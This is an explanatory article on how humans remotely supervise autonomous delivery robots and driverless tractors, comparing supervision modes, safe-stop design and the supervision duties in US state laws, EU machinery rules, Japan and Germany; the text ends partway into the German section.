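# Remote human supervision of autonomous ground robots: line-of-sight rules and takeover duties

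## What does a human supervisor of an autonomous robot do?

An autonomous ground robot is a land machine that steers, speeds up and brakes by itself for most of its work. Some carry takeaway food along sidewalks, and others pull implements across fields. A human supervisor watches such a robot, helps it when it cannot proceed, or has the power to stop it. Many laws allow these robots to operate only with a supervisor. Some require the supervisor to be close enough to see the robot, while others allow the supervisor to work at a screen in another city. "Supervision" covers several quite different jobs, and whether a remote supervisor can notice trouble and respond in time depends on which job they are doing.

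### Two machines and their fleets

Serve Robotics, a Californian company, runs small sidewalk robots of the kind that US state law usually calls personal delivery devices. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, describes a robot's working day. The robot leaves a depot in the morning, receives an order through a platform such as Uber Eats, drives to the restaurant and waits outside for staff to load the food. It then drives to the customer, who comes to the curb and unlocks the lid with the delivery app. Remote supervisors follow the fleet by video over the mobile network and help at intersections or where a robot cannot find a way through. Occasionally a robot breaks down or runs too low on battery to get home, and somebody nearby has to fetch it. The filing also lists human supervision, connectivity and software among the things that could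 cause a safety incident.

The supervisor of a driverless tractor has a different task. A farmer using one to pull a cultivator brings it to the field, loads the boundary and a pattern of parallel passes, checks that nobody is nearby and starts it. The tractor then works for hours while the farmer watches from the gate, from the cab of another machine or on a phone at home. Fewer strangers walk into a field than onto a sidewalk, but the tractor weighs tonnes, a clogged implement can spoil a lot of ground before anyone checks, and mobile coverage on farmland is often poor.

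Sidewalk fleets now have thousands of robots. Serve had over 2,000 delivery robots at the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, again gave a figure of 2,000 in November 2026, this time including hospital robots, according to Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, grew from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 at the end of 2025, according to Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*. In June 2026 it claimed to have more than 3,000 in eight countries (Starship Technologies, 2026). Coco Robotics has built more than 1,000 robots, according to Musa's *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (2026), though not all of them are necessarily in service. The companies themselves supply nearly all of these figures.

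### Who moves the robot, and what happens if the person does nothing

Supervision can fail when the supervisor gives a wrong command, but also when they doze off or look at another screen. So for each form of human involvement, it helps to ask who controls the movement and what the robot does if the person does nothing.

A driver in a tractor cab, or a person guiding a robot with a handheld controller, commands the machine's movement. If that person stops paying attention, the machine tends to carry on with its last command. Many machines therefore have a switch that cuts the power when the driver leaves the seat or lets go of the handle.

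A supervisor within sight of the robot has a lighter job. The robot drives itself while the supervisor walks beside it or stands at the edge of the field with a means of stopping it. The supervisor sees and hears the surroundings directly rather than over a network. If the supervisor stops paying attention, the robot keeps moving, and only its own sensors protect anyone in front of it. A line-of-sight rule requires this arrangement, often by limiting how far the supervisor can be from the robot.

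Engineers disagree about what counts as "remote" operation. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. Under J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, a person inside the vehicle can count as a remote driver if they sit outside the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls. A more recent working group also requires that the remote person have no direct view of the vehicle. This condition is more useful for robots on sidewalks and in fields, because the legal argument there is largely about who can see the robot.

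In remote driving, a person out of sight of the robot steers and brakes it in real time, usually while watching video from it. Shi and colleagues distinguish continuous remote driving, where a human drives the whole trip, from event-based remote driving, where a human drives an automated vehicle past an obstacle it cannot handle and the automation then resumes. If the remote driver does nothing, nobody is steering, so the robot must detect when commands stop arriving and halt. Coco relied on remote drivers until February 2026, when it launched a model that it says runs fully autonomously. That model's top speed on streets and bike lanes is 13 miles per hour, according to Jones (2026) in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*.

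In remote assistance, the robot does the driving and the supervisor helps it by identifying an object, interpreting a pedestrian's wave or approving a manoeuvre. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, built a simulation in which 23 participants guided automated cars through road works by drawing a path with the mouse, placing single waypoints or choosing among paths that the system offered. The car controlled its own speed, braking and collision avoidance. It did not check whether the participant's path led out of the road works, so a participant's guidance could still send it the wrong way. If a car's request went unanswered, the car waited and traffic backed up behind it.

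The line between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. Majstorović and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, classify drawing a path for the car as remote driving, but Colley and colleagues classify it as assistance because the car still controls its own speed and brakes. A law that allowed one and forbade the other would need to specify which category includes drawing a path.

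Remote monitoring means watching a robot's video or status without controlling it. A monitor may still be able to give a few simple commands. Shi and colleagues describe "remote intervention", in which the person can order a stop, release a waiting vehicle or sound the horn, but never steers. If the monitor does nothing, the robot carries on as before, so a pedestrian could not tell whether anyone was watching.

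Finally, a person may be on call, with nobody watching until the robot sends an alert or a passer-by telephones. Starship Technologies' *Robots rolling around the community* describes alerts that go to the company's "Mission Control", where a remote assistant picks them up. Other on-call staff work on the street. Serve has "robot wranglers" for machines that are stuck or under attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods*, and Coco's British contractor sends crews out to robots that are stuck or damaged. If no one answers the alert, the robot stays where it is. The weakness of this arrangement is that a robot whose software misreads the scene sends no alert.

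A robot keeps moving when the person watching it, on site or remotely, stops paying attention, whereas a robot whose request for assistance goes unanswered stays stopped. This difference matters more than the supervisor's job title, which companies do not always use carefully. Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?* describes the company's robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant", but its *7 million deliveries and counting* describes human assistants as only "on standby". The first page gives a total of 4 million deliveries, so it is probably older, and the practice may have changed in between, or the wording may just be loose. Either way, a regulator who read only one of the pages would have a wrong or incomplete idea of the job.

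As robots need less help, their supervisors generally spend less time driving them and more time waiting. *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that in January 2018 Starship's robots could cross a road unaided only half the time, and the company employed 100 people to control them remotely. Starship now claims that human help per kilometre has fallen by about 87 percent, according to Realtid.

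### One intervention, step by step

Suppose contractors have fenced off a curb ramp on a delivery robot's route. The robot's software may find no permitted path and send an alert, or the supervisor may spot the fence on the video before the robot gets there. The supervisor can spot it only by looking at the right camera feed. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, note that many interfaces show the feeds of several robots side by side on one screen. Where a person looks then depends on how conspicuous each feed is, how likely an event there seems, how much it would matter, and how much effort it takes to look. A quiet feed may draw little attention on all four counts, so the supervisor can miss the start of a problem there.

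The robot compresses its video and sends it over the mobile network to the control centre, where software may process it again before it reaches the screen. The supervisor therefore sees a slightly delayed and somewhat altered image of the corner. Engineers call this delay latency, and the supervisor's command is also delayed on its way back to the robot.

The supervisor then has to make sense of the picture. Shi and colleagues divide the human part of the work into sensing, planning and acting, a simplification of an older four-stage psychological model. Sensing means seeing the fence, the cyclist behind the robot and the car about to turn. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is around, what it means and what will happen next. A bystander on the corner already has most of this awareness, but a supervisor who opens the feed after an alert starts without it and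 must work out which way the robot is facing before deciding anything.

When planning, the supervisor chooses among the available remedies, such as telling the robot to wait, sending it back to the previous ramp, approving a short detour, driving it by hand or dispatching a crew. To act, the supervisor clicks a route or moves a joystick, the command crosses the network, and the robot's controller turns it into motion. A clicked route may need only one message, but driving with a joystick requires the supervisor to keep watching and correcting, and each correction is subject to both delays again.

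Once the robot moves, the supervisor must still check that the command had the intended effect and then hand control back. It can be unclear when to do so. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and stepped in when needed. The participants complained that they could not see all around the truck and did not know when it could take over again.

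At a fenced-off ramp, the robot can stand still while the supervisor decides what to do. There is much less time if a child runs out in front of it. Serve's newest robots can reach 11 miles per hour, or almost five metres per second. The robot would have to detect the child and send video, the supervisor would have to understand it and choose a command, and the robot would have to receive the command and brake, all within the few metres available. Companies therefore leave fast reactions to the robot and rely on the remote supervisor mainly for problems that can wait. A Starship robot slows for an object beside it and stops for one in front. If a car approaches after the robot has started to cross a road, the robot reverses to where it came from, according to Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022).

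### The safe stop

Waiting is possible because the robot can make a safe stop, which means that it stops by itself when it cannot continue safely or loses its connection. Nearly every form of remote supervision relies on this. If the video freezes or the supervisor steps away, the robot should come to a stop, and a stationary robot of about 35 kilograms cannot run into anybody.

Designs differ in what triggers a stop and where the robot stops. Serve advertises fail-safe mechanical braking, which normally means a brake that engages when the power fails. Starship's robots can keep working when the connection drops, according to Realtid, and they carry backup systems meant to get them to a safe place after a fault. Stopping on the spot is simpler and more reliable, but it is safe only if the robot is already in a safe place.

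Stopping is usually safe on a wide sidewalk, but a robot stopped halfway across a road is an obstacle that drivers do not expect. A robot stopped on a curb ramp can block a wheelchair user's only way off the road. Blocked accessibility ramps were among the main worries when the council of Glendale, California, debated delivery robots in March 2026. A tractor that stops in the middle of a field delays the day's work, but one that stops across a public lane at dusk could cause a fatal crash.

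On 15 January 2026, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*, a passenger train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on a level crossing. A witness quoted in Fox Business' *SEE IT* said that the robot had been there for about 15 minutes, and that a delivery driver had reported its position to Coco a few minutes before the train came. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure and said that "human safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. Both statements may well be true. If the hardware had failed, a remote command was unlikely to move the robot, however closely someone was watching. A person close enough to drag it clear, or a telephone call that stopped the train, could have helped.

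### Five tests of meaningful oversight

The Miami robot had a supervisor, according to the company, but the supervision achieved nothing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to distinguish real supervision from nominal supervision. They assume that oversight exists chiefly to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation and what would help (epistemic access), be able to decide on an action and follow it through (self-control), and have intentions that fit the role. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms.

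For the supervisor of a moving robot, these conditions can be recast as five tests: information, time, means, authority and attention.

The supervisor must have information, or epistemic access, which means being able to learn what is around the robot, what state it is in and what each possible command would do.

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine a supervisor's knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, but they don't make time a separate condition. A robot in traffic is often an extreme case. Time therefore needs its own test, because a supervisor with perfect video and an excellent stop button still fails if the collision comes before the command.

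A supervisor's causal power consists of means and authority. The means are working controls, a connection to the robot and, where the robot cannot move, a crew with a van. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Authority is permission to use the means. A supervisor who must ask a manager before halting a fleet, or who expects a reprimand for every late delivery, may have a working stop button but very little power. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment with a simulated choice of this kind, gives some support for this point. People who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt about their part, not how well they performed it.

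Sterz and colleagues treat attention as part of self-control, one of their four conditions for effective oversight. They argue that if overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight becomes ineffective. Reliable automation makes this worse, because people learn from long stretches without trouble that they don't need to look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to job design and recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy for the supervisor. Telling a bored supervisor to concentrate is cheaper than redesigning the job, but it probably doesn't help.

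None of the five covers fitting intentions, so a supervisor who does not care, or who means harm, can pass them all and still let the robot hit somebody. But good will is hard to inspect, whereas a legislator can require a camera, a staffing level or a stop button, and an inspector can check for it.

A high score on one test does not make up for a zero on another. In Miami, by the witness's account, the supervisor had minutes to act, and the driver's message gave the robot's position if the video had not. The supervision most likely failed on means. How much of each is enough depends on the machine and the place. A supervisor who is good enough for a 35-kilogram robot at walking pace may be far from good enough for a tractor. Sterz and colleagues also hold that what counts as enough varies for their own conditions.

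## What do US sidewalk-robot laws require of a supervisor?

Sidewalk robots in the United States operate mainly under state law. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted twenty states that had authorised them by the time Georgia's legislature took up the subject in 2022. In Virginia, Washington, Arizona, Texas and Iowa, the supervisor's job depends on the statute's wording, chiefly on whether somebody must monitor the robot or only be capable of monitoring it. A state that wanted meaningful oversight could instead specify staffing levels, reaction times or training.

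### Virginia's duty to monitor, and its repeal

Virginia passed the first US law on delivery robots in 2017. It covered robots that weighed less than 50 pounds empty and traveled no faster than 10 miles per hour. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) allowed a robot on a sidewalk, shared path or crosswalk only while an operator "is actively controlling or monitoring" its navigation and operation. The operator could be a company or its agent, a person aged 16 or older whom the company had put in charge of navigating the robot. "Actively" clearly applies to "controlling" and probably to "monitoring", though a lawyer could dispute the latter. The natural reading is that someone had to attend to every robot for as long as it was out.

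The same act defined the robot as a machine that could operate "with or without" active human control or monitoring. The legislature therefore knew that a robot might be able to travel unwatched when it prohibited robots from doing so.

The prohibition lasted three years, until the Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020) removed it. The act also raised the weight limit tenfold, to 500 pounds, added an insurance requirement, and let robots use the side of slow roads where they had no usable sidewalk. As the law stood on 20 July 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* requires brakes, an identifying number and obedience to traffic signals, but it does not require anyone to watch the robot. People who read only a summary of the bill could easily have missed this change. VPAP's *SB758* (2020), a page on a website that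 tracks Virginia politics, mentions the devices' new name, the new weight limit and the powers of local government, but not the end of the duty to monitor.

Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* still tells residents that humans monitor the robots remotely. Companies may well do this, but state law would not prevent them from stopping.

The definitions still contain a trace of the old duty. The Code of Virginia defines an operator as an entity or agent that "exercises direct physical control or monitoring" over the robot, and every robot must carry a means of identifying its operator. A prosecutor could argue that a lawful robot therefore needs an operator who monitors or controls it. The argument is weak because the legislature deleted the express duty. But the opposite reading has an odd result, because a company that neither controls nor monitors its robots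 may not be an "operator", and only operators must carry insurance.

### "Is monitoring" and "is capable of monitoring"

Washington came closest to Virginia's original rule. The Revised Code of Washington's *Operation* section lets a company run a robot only if an operator "is controlling or monitoring" its navigation and operation. The operator is a person, whom the code's *Definitions* section describes as an employee or agent with "the capability to control or monitor" the robot.

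An early version of Washington's bill required the operator to be "actively controlling or monitoring" the robot, according to a summary by the Association of Washington Cities (2019), but the enacted text omits "actively". A company could cite the omission as evidence that legislators meant to require less than constant attention. An injured pedestrian's lawyer could reply that "is monitoring" already means monitoring at that moment, so "actively" added nothing.

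Arizona requires less. The Arizona Revised Statutes' *Operator* section lets a business run a robot if a human agent "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. A person can be capable of monitoring a robot while watching another one or doing something else entirely. Because "or" joins the two abilities, a person who could watch the robot but had no controls would also satisfy the clause.

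A second provision makes Arizona's law somewhat stricter than that. The *Operation requirements* section of the Arizona Revised Statutes also requires the robot to "be monitored or controlled" so that it does not unreasonably interfere with other traffic, including pedestrians. The clause does not specify who must monitor or control the robot, and a company might claim that its software does.

Texas law contains both requirements, a capable supervisor and actual supervision, but links them in a way that may cancel the second. The Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* requires a human agent with "the capability to monitor or exercise physical control" over the robot. It then requires that the robot "be monitored or controlled as provided by" the earlier clause, which requires only a capability. A company can argue that having a capable person available is all the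 monitoring the law requires. Courts usually try to avoid a reading that leaves a provision with no effect, but the company's argument is probably stronger, because the drafters used the stronger phrase "actively monitor" elsewhere in the same chapter, when defining a cargo carrier that stays within 25 feet of its user.

Iowa's definition of a personal delivery device covers only robots that a person can supervise remotely, but it does not require anyone to supervise them. The Iowa Code's *Personal Delivery Devices* chapter defines the device as a machine whose technology enables it to operate "with the remote support and supervision of a natural person". A robot that nobody could supervise from a distance would fall outside the definition and lose the chapter's permission to use the sidewalk. Texas uses nearly the same words, and so did Arizona's 2020 bill, according to Vote Smart's *Increases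 Autonomous Vehicle Delivery*. Tennessee and West Virginia define their robots the way Virginia does, as machines that can run with or without active human control or monitoring, according to LegiList's *HB 1684* (2026) and the West Virginia Code's *Definitions*. That wording does not even require that the robot be equipped for supervision.

Iowa places firmer duties on the company than Arizona or Texas does. An agent must be able to monitor the robot "and remotely exercise physical control" over it, so a video feed without controls is not enough. The company must also ensure that the robot "is monitored or controlled by an agent" while it is engaged. An agent is an officer, an employee or another person authorised to act for the business, which seems to rule out leaving the monitoring to software. A breach is a simple misdemeanor.

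### Watching without acting

Even Iowa's second duty lets the supervisor either monitor or control the robot, as do the duties in Washington, Arizona and Texas. A supervisor who watches a robot roll into the path of a wheelchair user and does nothing has still monitored it, and so has satisfied the supervision clause. The robot's movement probably violates a separate rule, since Arizona, Texas and Iowa all require robots to yield to pedestrians.

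The company is normally responsible for that breach, although compensation for an injury is a separate question. All three states treat the business as the operator when they assess whether a robot complied with the rules, except when an agent controls the robot outside the scope of their job, such as an employee who drives it into the road for fun. A supervisor who is bored or asleep is not controlling the robot, so the exception does not seem to cover them and the company remains the operator.

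### One supervisor, 20 robots and an alert

Suppose a company assigns 20 robots to one on-call supervisor, who does other work and opens a robot's video only when that robot sends an alert.

The company would almost certainly have broken Virginia's 2017 law whenever the robots were moving and no alert was open. Virginia's current law does not require the company to have a supervisor. Texas probably allows the arrangement, because the supervisor could open any of the 20 feeds at any time.

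In Arizona the supervisor satisfies the first provision because they are capable of monitoring the robot. Whether they satisfy the second depends on what the alerts cover. If a robot parks across a curb ramp and doesn't detect that it is in the way, it sends no alert, and it is hard to argue that anyone was monitoring it to prevent interference with pedestrians. A company whose robots reliably sent alerts when they blocked the way would have a better defence.

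Washington and Iowa are the difficult cases, because both require monitoring in the present tense and neither defines it. In ordinary speech, a supervisor who responds to alerts from 20 robots is monitoring them, just as a nurse at a desk who responds to bedside alarms is monitoring the patients. But Washington requires monitoring of the robot's "navigation and operation", and a person who hears about navigation only after it has failed has hardly been monitoring it. Iowa's text is worse for the company because it covers capability in one section and actual monitoring in another, and the second would add very little if standing by were enough. The arrangement is therefore more likely to be unlawful in Iowa than in Texas, though a company could still make a reasonable case for it.

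The company could remove most of the legal doubt by putting all 20 feeds on one wall and telling the supervisor to keep looking at them. That would probably satisfy the laws in Washington and Iowa, and perhaps even Virginia's old law. But the supervisor would still have to divide their attention among 20 feeds, and none of the verbs in these laws limits how many robots one person can supervise.

### What the statutes leave out

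A limit on numbers would have to come from a separate rule. The table compares four states' laws on such a limit and on seven other matters that affect whether supervision works. It covers the provisions written for these robots in Virginia, Texas and Iowa, as well as Washington's definitions and its operating requirements as certified in September 2023.

| Matter | Virginia | Washington | Texas | Iowa |
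|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Latency | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Response time | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Training | No rule, but an agent must be at least 16 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Supervisor's location | No rule | Remote, with no place specified | Remote, with no place specified | Remote, with no place specified |
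| Loss of connection | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Incident reports | No rule | To local police within 48 hours | No rule | No rule |
| Minimum liability insurance | $100,000 for all of an operator's robots together | $100,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

These states regulate what happens after an accident more closely than the supervision that might prevent one. All four require insurance, though the amounts are modest. Virginia's minimum applies to the "combined operations" of the robots under an operator's control, so a company with 500 robots doesn't have to carry more insurance than a company with one. The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB2836*, which took effect in July 2020, uses the same formula and figure. In either state, a company can double the number of robots per supervisor without having to buy more insurance.

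Only Washington requires companies to report incidents. The company must tell the local police within 48 hours about any incident that injures someone, or that damages property above the threshold for reporting a traffic accident. It must also register an agent in the state to deal with traffic infractions and incidents, though that agent need not be the supervisor, who could be in another state or country. In Virginia, Texas and Iowa, a robot that complies with the rules does not count as a vehicle, so drivers' ordinary duty to report a crash may not apply to it. City councils there might have to rely on the companies to tell them how often robots hit people.

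US sidewalk-robot laws contain very little about the supervisors themselves. In Virginia, a 16-year-old with no training could legally supervise a 500-pound robot. California has gone further for driverless cars, with a law signed on 30 September 2026 that will regulate the location and licensing of their remote drivers, mostly from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

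The most surprising gap concerns lost connections, because nearly every form of remote supervision relies on the robot stopping safely. All four states require brakes that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, and Iowa requires that stop to take a reasonably safe time and distance. None of them requires the brakes to engage when the connection fails, or has any other rule on connections. Virginia forbids a robot to block a public right-of-way, and Texas and Iowa forbid it to obstruct other traffic, including pedestrians, so a robot that stops across a curb ramp may break the law whatever made it stop. A robot that kept driving without a connection might break the monitoring rule in Washington and Iowa, since nobody can monitor a robot that has stopped sending data.

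### Why the wording is so loose

Legislators have mostly explained why they wanted robots and have said little about why they chose a particular verb for the supervisor's duty. Rick Ward, who sponsored Louisiana's 2021 law, told a House committee that he imagined pharmacies and restaurants making short deliveries to nearby homes (Insurance Journal, 2021). Todd Jones, the sponsor in Georgia, argued in 2022 that robots on the streets needed requirements. Companies had made only limited use of them in the state while it had no rules, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *New law set to bring delivery robots to Georgia* (2022). When Jones returned with amendments in January 2026, he told WSB-TV that he wanted to balance convenience and safety (*New bill may put regulations on food delivery robots in Atlanta*, 2026). These are reasons to legalise the robots, but they fit a strict duty to monitor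 about as well as a loose one.

Businesses have made similar arguments. The Georgia Restaurant Association's *GRA State of the Session* (2026) endorsed Jones's amendments because faster crossings would get food to customers sooner. In Tennessee, DoorDash's director of policy development spoke to the Senate committee considering the state's 2026 bill. The bill was meant to update the law for robots that travel somewhat faster and leave the sidewalk, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to expand rules for delivery robots* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing that may contain errors.

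The reasons for the loose verbs therefore have to be inferred, and money is an obvious one. When Virginia's law was new, Starship's robots still needed frequent human help, so a duty to watch every one of them cost the company little. As robots need less help, the same duty means paying people who mostly wait. The phrase "capable of monitoring" lets a company assign more robots to each supervisor without going back to the legislature. Some drafters may also have copied another state's law, since the clauses in Texas, Arizona and Iowa closely resemble each other, down to the exception for a person who merely "dispatches" the robot.

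A more principled defence is that a legislature should set rules for the robot's behaviour, hold the company to them, and let the company decide how much supervision the robot needs. A police officer can see that a robot has blocked a ramp or failed to yield, but not whether a remote supervisor is looking at the right screen. A strict duty to watch might also produce only supervisors who sit in front of screens but have stopped paying attention.

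This is a reasonable way to regulate a slow, light machine, but it only works if someone finds out when the rules are broken. A robot blocking a ramp may have moved before an officer arrives, and a near miss leaves nothing to inspect. Only the company knows how many robots the supervisor was overseeing at the time. A state that drops the duty to monitor and doesn't ask for incident reports, as Virginia has done, has little way of knowing whether its rules on behaviour are working.

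### The 2026 amendments

State legislatures returned to these laws in 2026, mainly to let robots go faster or to more places. Georgia's governor signed Jones's amendments on 11 May, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 986* (2026). The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986* (2026) raises the sidewalk speed limit from four to seven miles per hour and requires a moving robot to make a sound when it comes within six feet of a vehicle, a pedestrian or a person in a wheelchair. The amendments do not change what the law requires of a supervisor. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Georgia's original bill in 2022 required monitoring by someone able to take control at any time.

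Tennessee enacted its bill on 16 March. The law clarifies where robots may travel and confirms that local governments can regulate or prohibit them within the limits of state law, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1625* (2026).

The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026) went furthest. The version that both chambers passed opens the shoulders and sides of roads with speed limits of up to 55 miles per hour, up from 35, and lets robots travel there at up to 20 miles per hour (almost nine metres per second). It also removes the requirement to display lights at night and the ban on crossing faster roads. It keeps the existing requirement that the robot "is monitored or controlled by an agent" of the business. Legislators first applied that wording to robots on slower roads, where a supervisor who noticed a problem late had more time to deal with it.

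Legislators in states without such a law are still proposing to require only that a supervisor be able to control the robot. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026), a bill from February, would require a human agent who is "capable of monitoring and exercising control" over the robot. The agent would need controls as well as a screen, as in Iowa, but unlike Iowa's chapter, the bill does not require anyone to use them. A supervisor with 20 robots would comply while looking at none of them. The bill would also bar local governments from imposing any further requirement on the company.

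## Which laws spell out a duty to take over?

US sidewalk-robot statutes describe the supervisor's job in only a verb or two. Other laws describe it more fully, and a few impose a takeover duty, which is a legal duty to stop, redirect or drive an autonomous robot when circumstances require. The value of such a duty depends on who must intervene, what triggers the duty, how fast the person must respond, how many machines one person may supervise, and what happens if the connection fails. Germany's rules for driving a car remotely cover nearly all of these points. Laws on delivery robots and farm machines cover fewer of them and rely more on the machine to keep people safe.

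### The EU's rules for autonomous machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the European Union. According to the text as consolidated in May 2026, it applies from 20 January 2027. Machines that lawfully reached the market before that date can stay on sale.

The regulation covers delivery robots more clearly than driverless tractors. It excludes cars, lorries and agricultural tractors that come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but not machinery mounted on them. It covers a purpose-built weeding robot that is not legally a tractor. It probably also covers a sidewalk robot, which is a powered machine with moving parts, built for a specific job. The regulation governs how the robot is built, while national law determines whether it may use a sidewalk.

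The third annex defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the machine must ensure all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". (An operator here is a person who runs, installs or maintains the machine, not a company.) The supervisor, the person responsible for supervising the machine, works through a "supervisory function". The annex defines this as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. EU law therefore allows for a supervisor who is not watching all the time, which is hard to reconcile with Iowa's statute.

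A machine needs a supervisory function only "where relevant". If it has one, the information it sends must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. A manufacturer whose robots regularly misclassified dangerous scenes as safe, and so sent no alert, would have trouble proving compliance.

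The supervisor can give only three commands: stop, start, and move to a safe position and a safe state. At a fenced-off curb ramp, the supervisor could send a delivery robot back from the edge of the road, but steering it around the fence seems to go beyond these commands. A company that wanted its supervisors to steer would probably have to treat steering as a separate, remote-controlled mode. Under the regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is its driver, and remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The same person could therefore switch between supervisor and driver, with different safety rules applying to the robot in each case.

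The machine may accept the three commands only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area "directly or indirectly" and its protective devices are working. Watching by video is therefore as acceptable as watching from the field gate. Read literally, the rule also prevents a supervisor whose video has frozen from ordering a stop, because stopping is one of the three commands. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this and were presumably worried about people starting machines they couldn't see. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the machine stop automatically when the video fails.

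The regulation comes close to requiring such a stop, because the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. A broken connection presumably makes the function inactive, since the supervisor no longer receives anything, but the text does not mention connections here or set a deadline for the machine to stop. A manufacturer of field robots could argue that the function remains active during a ten-second gap in mobile coverage. The function can also be active without an attentive supervisor, so a robot could comply while sending correct alerts that no one is there to see.

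The regulation can allow for an absent supervisor because it requires the machine itself to provide the immediate protection of people. An autonomous machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's order. If a supervisor presses "start" while a child stands in front of the robot, the robot should still not run into the child. A steering failure must not affect the machine's safety either.

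The regulation imposes duties on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a supervisor who ignores an alert does not breach it. It sets no response time and no supervision ratio (the number of robots assigned to one supervisor at a time). Member states may add rules to protect people while a machine is in use, if the rules do not require changes to a compliant machine. A country could therefore require someone to answer the alerts. Without such a national rule, the supervisor will be able to intervene but will have no specific duty to do so.

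### Japan's rules for small robots and driverless services

Japan regulates sidewalk robots and driverless road vehicles separately. Small delivery robots have been allowed on public roads since April 2023, with people monitoring them remotely in groups, according to TransportXtra's *Automated local delivery robots to begin legal service in Japan* (2023). In December 2022, during the third phase of two years of testing in Tokyo, the organisers used two petrol stations as charging bases for four robots.

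Japan's revised Road Traffic Act calls these robots remotely operated small vehicles, limits them to six kilometres per hour and has them follow much the same rules as pedestrians. A company notifies the local public safety commission before it starts but does not need a permit. A remote operator must work the controls reliably and move the robot at a speed and in a way that does not endanger others. This duty falls on an individual and concerns the outcome, so a supervisor who watched a robot roll into a wheelchair user without reacting would struggle to show that they had met it, although they would satisfy the monitoring clauses in several US states. The duty is harder to apply when one person monitors a group of self-driving robots, because it is unclear whether that person is operating any particular robot.

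Driverless road services need a permit. The company that holds it must follow an approved plan, train its staff and mark its vehicles, according to a summary from SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving. The company also appoints a supervisor, whose first duty is to monitor whether the remote-monitoring equipment is working. If it is not, the supervisor must end the operation immediately. The takeover duty is therefore triggered by a fault in the supervisor's equipment, not by events on the road, which makes some sense because the vehicle is supposed to handle the road by itself.

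The permit system also provides for staff who go to the scene after a traffic accident. A duty that applies only after an accident would have come too late for the Coco robot in Miami, but it does allow for problems that someone has to handle in person.

According to Legal 500, Japan's draft requirements said the supervisor must not be blind or deaf, must be able to use the monitoring system, and must not be otherwise unfit for the role. The draft did not explicitly require a driving licence, although the supervisor has some responsibilities under traffic law, such as preventing illegal parking after a service ends.

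In the Japanese town of Eiheiji, an approval of March 2021 allowed one remote operator to supervise up to three small automated vehicles, which could travel at no more than 12 kilometres per hour in automated mode, according to SIP-adus. The limit was three even though the route is very easy for a road vehicle. The vehicles follow a wire in the surface of a path about two kilometres long, which runs along a disused railway and is otherwise open only to cyclists and pedestrians. In March 2023 their system became the first in Japan to gain approval at Level 4, at which the vehicle needs no human to take over, according to METI, the Japanese economy ministry. The company then applied for a permit to run the service under the new rules.

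China's transport ministry set the same limit in its December 2023 guidelines, which let fully driverless taxis in designated areas rely on remote safety staff, with at least one person for every three cars. A taxi in city traffic can need help far more suddenly than a cart following a wire at a jogger's speed. Officials probably chose three in both cases because it seemed cautious, not because anyone had measured how many vehicles a person could handle in each setting.

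### Two kinds of supervision in Germany

German law distinguishes between a person who helps a driverless vehicle and a person who remotely drives an ordinary one. The first role dates from a 2021 act and a 2022 ordinance, according to the KBA, the federal motor transport authority. The act allows driverless vehicles to run in defined areas under "technical supervision".

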